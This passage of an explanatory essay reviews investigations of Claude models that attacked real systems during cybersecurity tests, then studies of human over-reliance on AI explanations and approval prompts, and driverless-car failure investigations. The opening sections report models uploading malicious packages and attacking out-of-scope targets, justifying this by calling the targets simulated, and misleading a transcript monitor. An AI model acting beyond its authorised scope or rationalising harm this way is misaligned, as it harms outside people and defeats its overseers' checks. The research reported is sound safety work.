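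The company disclosed three of the incidents in July. The models had often written that the systems they reached were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that they believed this, "arguably reasonably", and that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended).

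A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July reading. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

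The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If a false belief caused the attacks, accurate information about the test environment should prevent them. If pressure to finish the task produced both the attack and the belief, a model with better information may find another justification for attacking.

### Was the simulation claim Mythos 5's real reason?

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic tested this claim in several ways.

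Researchers first showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation after 72%, and not addressed the question after 27%.

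This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, and that something in the context of the run changed how it interpreted them. It doesn't show that the model recognised them at the time. The comparison also exaggerates the bias somewhat, because researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody asked during the run, and the copies had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement would give any reader some reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

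The next experiment is closer to the basic test. Researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, edited the evidence it had, and let it continue for five turns.

| Evidence at the decision point | Model writes that the internet may be real | Model acts outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 11% | about 45% |
| Stronger signs of a real system | about 88% | about 45% |
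| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

If the model had acted because it believed the internet was simulated, it should have acted less often as it acknowledged more often that the internet might be real. The rate of action stayed about the same. In one rerun, the model wrote that the repository looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and that the model was "proceeding regardless".

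The result does not show that Mythos 5 accepted that it would do harm. When researchers asked at the end of such reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases with the stronger evidence and 10% without it, and the error bars overlapped. Many of the models' statements that the internet might be real were apparently hedges. The original prompt still contained the false statement about internet access.

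Researchers then added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its view of the environment therefore did matter, but its behaviour changed only when it was certain that the host was real. On the simplest reading, the model continued as long as it could describe the target as simulated.

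The added line may have worked as a warning as well as information. In another experiment, researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came just before the action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns between the reminder and the action. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action partly because it has already started it. An investigator would be unlikely to discover this cause by reading the model's stated reasons.

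### What questioning and activations added

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, Mythos 5 said in nearly nine in ten answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it said so in almost none, even though the evidence that the system was real had grown.

The model's answers depended on how it was questioned as well as on the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

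Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. That is true if the model had a settled belief, but it may not have had one, in which case it could have formed each answer when asked.

Finally, researchers used two tools to inspect the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description of what it seems to represent. The "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

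In 234 actions, the model explicitly wrote that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

Some of the tool's descriptions of the model's answers to questions were more striking, such as "building a justification for continuing". Stable signals of this kind appeared in only 103 of 2,430 answers. The model was also writing arguments for continuing, so the tool may have just described the text. Anthropic treats all these results as weak evidence. Even a reliable signal that the environment was real would show only that the network represented this information, not that the information affected the action.

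### Stated reasons that held up better

The same methods gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real but that the exercise authorised the attack. Anthropic tested both parts of this explanation by editing the transcript.

| Edit | Model engages with the real company's system |
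|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as the model's explanation implied. Evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining activity under the notice was reading data. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the decision.

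The stated reason was still a bad one. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it did not. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. One reason to want faithful explanations is that they can expose careless decisions.

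The third case shows that a single run can mislead. An internal research model attacked an outside company's system, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. In July Anthropic cautiously cited this as a sign that more advanced models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was probably lucky. The stated reason was still relevant, because the model never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always stopped when they added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real.

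Anthropic examined the fourth incident in less depth. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which never described its environment as simulated and treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. The model had tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

### When a model's answers and actions disagree

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran similar experiments after a separate incident in its own tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project.

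In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

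After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Whatever produced the model's answers evidently had much less influence on its actions.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Opus 5.5 did not. But when researchers instead asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

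Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked about the maintainer. Mythos 5 used them most often. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of bias, and that evidence doesn't depend on the model having insight into its own reasoning.

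A weakness of these experiments is that the environments really were simulated, so a model that writes that its target isn't real and then attacks may be giving an excuse or drawing a correct conclusion. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of this comparison. In 89% of runs on a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

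Anthropic met the same difficulty when it simulated the circumstances of the incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. AISI recommends that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation, because models may say the same in real use.

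### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Which considerations the model wrote down, and when | The model may omit or misstate what influenced it |
| Questioning the model | Information it did not volunteer | Answers change with the wording and the supposed audience |
| Rerunning edited transcripts | Whether a factor changes the action | Edits may look artificial, and earlier misbehaviour in the transcript may encourage more |
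| Inspecting activations | Possible differences between the text and the model's internal state | The autoencoder can invent descriptions, and the template lens scores only single words |

Anthropic trusts the reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure about reruns and activations, whose results are sensitive to technical details. This order seems wrong for deciding what caused an action. Reading the reasoning and questioning the model both depend on the model being able and willing to report its reasons accurately, which is what is in doubt. Only the reruns change a possible cause and measure the effect. Anthropic itself is most confident in results that compare different conditions, as the reruns do, because a language model that classifies outputs too strictly or too leniently will usually do so in every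 condition.

The methods are best used in sequence. The reasoning suggests a cause, such as the belief that a target is simulated, and the reruns test it. Activations could in principle suggest causes that the model never wrote down, but there is not yet good evidence that they help. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, help to evaluate explanations of how a small model, Qwen3-8B, behaves. With reasoning switched on, an evaluator that saw only the transcript scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the tools did not improve on this. Results might differ for larger models or better tools.

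### Independent checks on the assessment

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it chose the decision points, the edits and the questions. It used language models to classify most of the outputs, and its staff could not check them all by hand. But the September assessment was considerably less flattering than the July account, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

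AISI's experiments, done outside the company, support the main finding, though they concern a different incident. They are not completely independent, because the two organisations shared and discussed their findings while they worked.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, should provide a more independent check. In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

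METR's other recent work on Anthropic is separate from that inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a company report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. In a November evaluation, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 can do AI research.

### Why imperfect reasoning text is still useful

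Anthropic's tests of its monitors show that a model's written reasoning can either mislead a monitor or help it. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had noticed. A cautious operator could therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

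Reasoning text can also suggest why a model stopped short of an attack. In AISI's 100 scenarios, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, although GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might carry out an attack if the obstacles were removed, which engineers can test. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot easily verify what the models wrote, but consider the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident at all.

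A model's statement deserves less weight if it makes the model's task easier. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable. This counted against its own plan, so it is fairly strong evidence that the model had taken the danger into account. Its later statements that the repository was simulated are much weaker evidence because they removed an obstacle to the plan. In 2025, Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that monitoring reasoning text can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

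A model's reasoning text can also show that its output is misleading, which someone who read only the output would miss. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning.

If developers reward or penalise a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but discovered in 2026 that it had done it by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to configuration errors and has since added technical safeguards.

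An operator can directly check the stated reason for many everyday decisions. If a customer disputes a rejected refund, the shop can copy the claim, change the fact the agent cited, and run the agent on it twenty more times at little cost. The Claude runs, by contrast, lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic reran only parts of them.

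## Testing whether explanations help people trust the right decisions

An explanation can give the real reason for a decision and still not help the person who must accept or reject it. Designers often assume that explanations will help. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, for example, recommends them partly so that nuclear workers and regulators will trust the robot. To test whether such trust is well placed, researchers must count how often people accept the agent's correct decisions and how often they accept its incorrect ones.

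### Measuring reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 of the refund agent's decisions, and 90 of them are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 80 of 90 (89%) | 88 of 90 (98%) |
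| Wrong decisions accepted | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Correct outcomes | 85 | 89 |

An outcome is correct if the clerk accepts a right decision or rejects a wrong one. With explanations, the clerk accepts more decisions and gets more correct outcomes, but is much worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions falls from 39 percentage points to 8. Accuracy rises only because most of the agent's decisions are right, so accepting more of them usually adds more correct outcomes than it removes.

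Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of each kind of error. If rejecting a right decision costs *R* and accepting a wrong one costs *A*, the clerk's errors cost 10*R* + 5*A* without explanations and 2*R* + 9*A* with them. Explanations therefore save money only if *A* is less than 2*R*. The next table assumes that each wrongly rejected decision costs £5 in staff time.

| | Each wrong acceptance costs £8 | Each wrong acceptance costs £40 |
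|---|---|---|
| Clerk without explanations | £90 | £250 |
| Clerk with explanations | £82 | £370 |
| No clerk, every decision accepted | £80 | £400 |

Accepting everything costs 10*A* and is the cheapest option whenever *A* is less than 2*R*. So in this example, whenever the explanations save money, the shop would save even more by dropping the review.

Acceptance rates can also exaggerate the agent's influence, because people might have reached the same answer alone. To account for this, some researchers ask participants for their own answer first and count how often participants switch. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

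### When explanations mainly persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports the classic experiment. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. They got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, along with its stated confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

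On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. With the AI's advice, people reached 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. These averages barely differ because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Explanations had the same two effects on the test questions. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

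Later experiments have produced broadly similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the beer experiment, where the standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, that would be less than half a percentage point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. No type of explanation, including counterfactual explanations, did significantly better than another. Haag measured only accuracy, and the clerk's example shows that accuracy can rise even when over-reliance gets much worse.

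In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate. But they also made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so people had not become better at spotting errors.

Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people accepted the AI's advice more often, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the two assessments disagreed, people's decisions didn't change.

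### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people rely too much on an AI when checking its answer takes too much effort. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

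In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance considerably. The paper's estimates appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route. Writing the route out as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, because following it took so much work. Raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

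In a small follow-up, the software coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. This case is unusually favourable because every error left a visible mark, which most wrong decisions by a refund agent would not. Still, explanations are more useful when people can check them. A clerk can check "the return period ended on 3 May" in seconds if the delivery record is shown beside it, but has no way to check a paragraph about how carefully the agent weighed the claim.

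Sources can help in the same way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers and increased reliance on its right ones, though it notes that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Merely making an explanation longer seems to do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong.

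### People checking an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer, because a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to present those steps. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent that used GPT-5, a model from 2025. Half the answers were wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's actions with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

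When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The sample is too small to establish the size of any of these effects. The design may explain the false confidence, because the checklist showed a green tick even if the agent had wrongly classed a requirement as met.

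Participants in the same project often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports a similar habit among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find defects in a coding agent's work that the supplied checks miss. They gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent, and in a third of the tasks the agent's code had such a defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

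### Expertise, time and a first opinion

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than familiarity with AI tools. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Thinking style may matter too. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations increased over-reliance among people who enjoy effortful thinking more and reduced it among those who enjoy it less.

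Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't prove that more time would have helped them catch more defects. But regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they check less when they are in a hurry.

People may also judge advice better if they have formed their own opinion first. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* warns that showing the AI's answer at the start can anchor people and make it hard for them to think independently, and suggests showing it only after they have given their own. But the person then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

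### Stated confidence and forced reflection

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

Stated confidence belongs to the second group. It is quick to read, and some participants in the review experiments followed a simple rule, such as accepting any advice above 85%. But it doesn't help people catch mistakes the model is confident about, and it has to be accurate. The researchers had to correct their model's confidence scores before showing them. LLM agents' stated confidence may be even less reliable, since Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' ratings of their own work on airline tasks were no better than chance at identifying failures.

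The same researchers also highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

Forced reflection makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well choose a less effective one.

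### Approval prompts

Many LLM agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user must then decide whether to rely on the agent, often with only the command itself as an explanation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to test users on commands they should reject.

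Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that approves or blocks each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

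Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which is also needed to measure reliance. Still, the falling rate is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

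People do scrutinise some requests, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts and are easier to understand, though users may also reject them for reasons of taste. By contrast, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example and analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

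Users also approve more freely as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data in which new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Both explanations probably apply to some users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have replaced step-by-step approval with watching for problems.

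In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Stopping it also left tasks unfinished. Supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed.

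### Track records instead of explanations

If explanations mostly persuade, a record of past results may be a better basis for trust. Coleman and colleagues call demonstrated reliability a precondition of trust. A record is also harder to fake with fluent writing. In the clerk's example, somebody who accepted everything because they knew only that the agent is right 90% of the time would get 90 correct outcomes, more than the clerk achieved with or without explanations. A record for each type of claim would be more useful, because it could show the clerk which types the agent often gets wrong.

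The main objection is that a record is little help in judging an unusual case, which may have no precedent. It can also hide a flaw in the cases it covers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* cites a medical model that learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. A plausible reason is that hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively. If so, the model's predictions would have matched past results, and a good record would have hidden the danger of using it to decide who needs treatment. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw an explanation of how the model worked as a whole.

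An AI's good record can also make people less alert. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described becoming "mindless" once the AI was evidently doing a good job. In their experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from just six people.

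The objection shows that records are not enough, but it doesn't show that explanations provide what records lack. The asthma explanation helped experts who had plenty of time to examine a whole model, while a clerk with an unusual claim has a few minutes to judge one decision. An explanation will help the clerk only if it points to something they can check. A shop could therefore use the agent's record to decide which types of claim need review, and show the clerk the evidence for each decision. For claims unlike any in the record, the clerk could decide before seeing the agent's answer. That would be slow, but such claims should be rare.

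## Investigating failures of driverless vehicles

Accident investigators can spend more than a year studying a few seconds of driving, and they can obtain the vehicle's records. After failures by Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars on US roads, these records showed much of what the software had represented just before it went wrong. The records do not yet establish whether Waymo fixed the problem.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

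On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, but it incorrectly predicted where she would go.

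| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
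| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement. It assumed that unknown objects stay still and that vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane. Neither assumption fits someone walking across the road. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but it never consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

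The detection came early enough to prevent the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, it needed about 29 metres to stop, plus the distance it would travel while the braking built up. When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop.

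Uber's engineers had also deliberately delayed emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was inactive because it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was driving.

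This design depended on an attentive operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked such recordings but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

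Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it could not avoid a collision. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is evidence for the repair, but from a case the engineers already knew about when they made the changes.

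### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a San Francisco crossing against a red light. The collision threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

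Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes of the collision for Cruise. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Pulling over after a minor collision can be sensible because it clears the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

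Cruise's handling of the evidence became a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Its timeline shows how quickly the company could have known what had happened:

- Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman, which ended before the dragging.
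- At 2:14 a.m., a 45-second video from nine cameras became available. It showed the dragging, but nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had uploaded.
- By 2:23 a.m., an internal database held a contractor's photographs of the scene, some of which showed a trail of blood.
- At 3:45 a.m., a senior engineer who had studied data from the company's remote-assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath.

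More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators later that day. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. In the briefings, employees played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging and waited for officials to ask about it. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

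Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that employees had intended to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, it interviewed no regulators, and it could not establish conclusively which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash that left out the dragging. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

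### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

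The incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from the bus cameras it uses to catch illegal passing. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a school police official who said that bus drivers had reported none of the violations. By 20 November the district had found 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

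Waymo traced the behaviour to a software update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars are designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

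The feature for keeping out of the way was older than the August release and had not previously caused this behaviour. The problem arose from its interaction with the new predictions, much as the corridor robots collided after an update changed the timing of one robot's lamp. The software also prioritised the two rules wrongly, because a driver's duty to stay stopped for a school bus should override the aim of not obstructing it.

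Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, found the cause and wrote a correction, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

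This causal account is unusually clear, with a specific change, a mechanism and a date, but it doesn't cover every incident. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), schools in Atlanta had reported six cases since May, so at least one happened before the August release. The violations FOX 7 Austin describes go back to the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo's first known case. The recall report refers to *increased* rates of passing, which implies that cars sometimes passed buses before the release.

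### Violations after the repair

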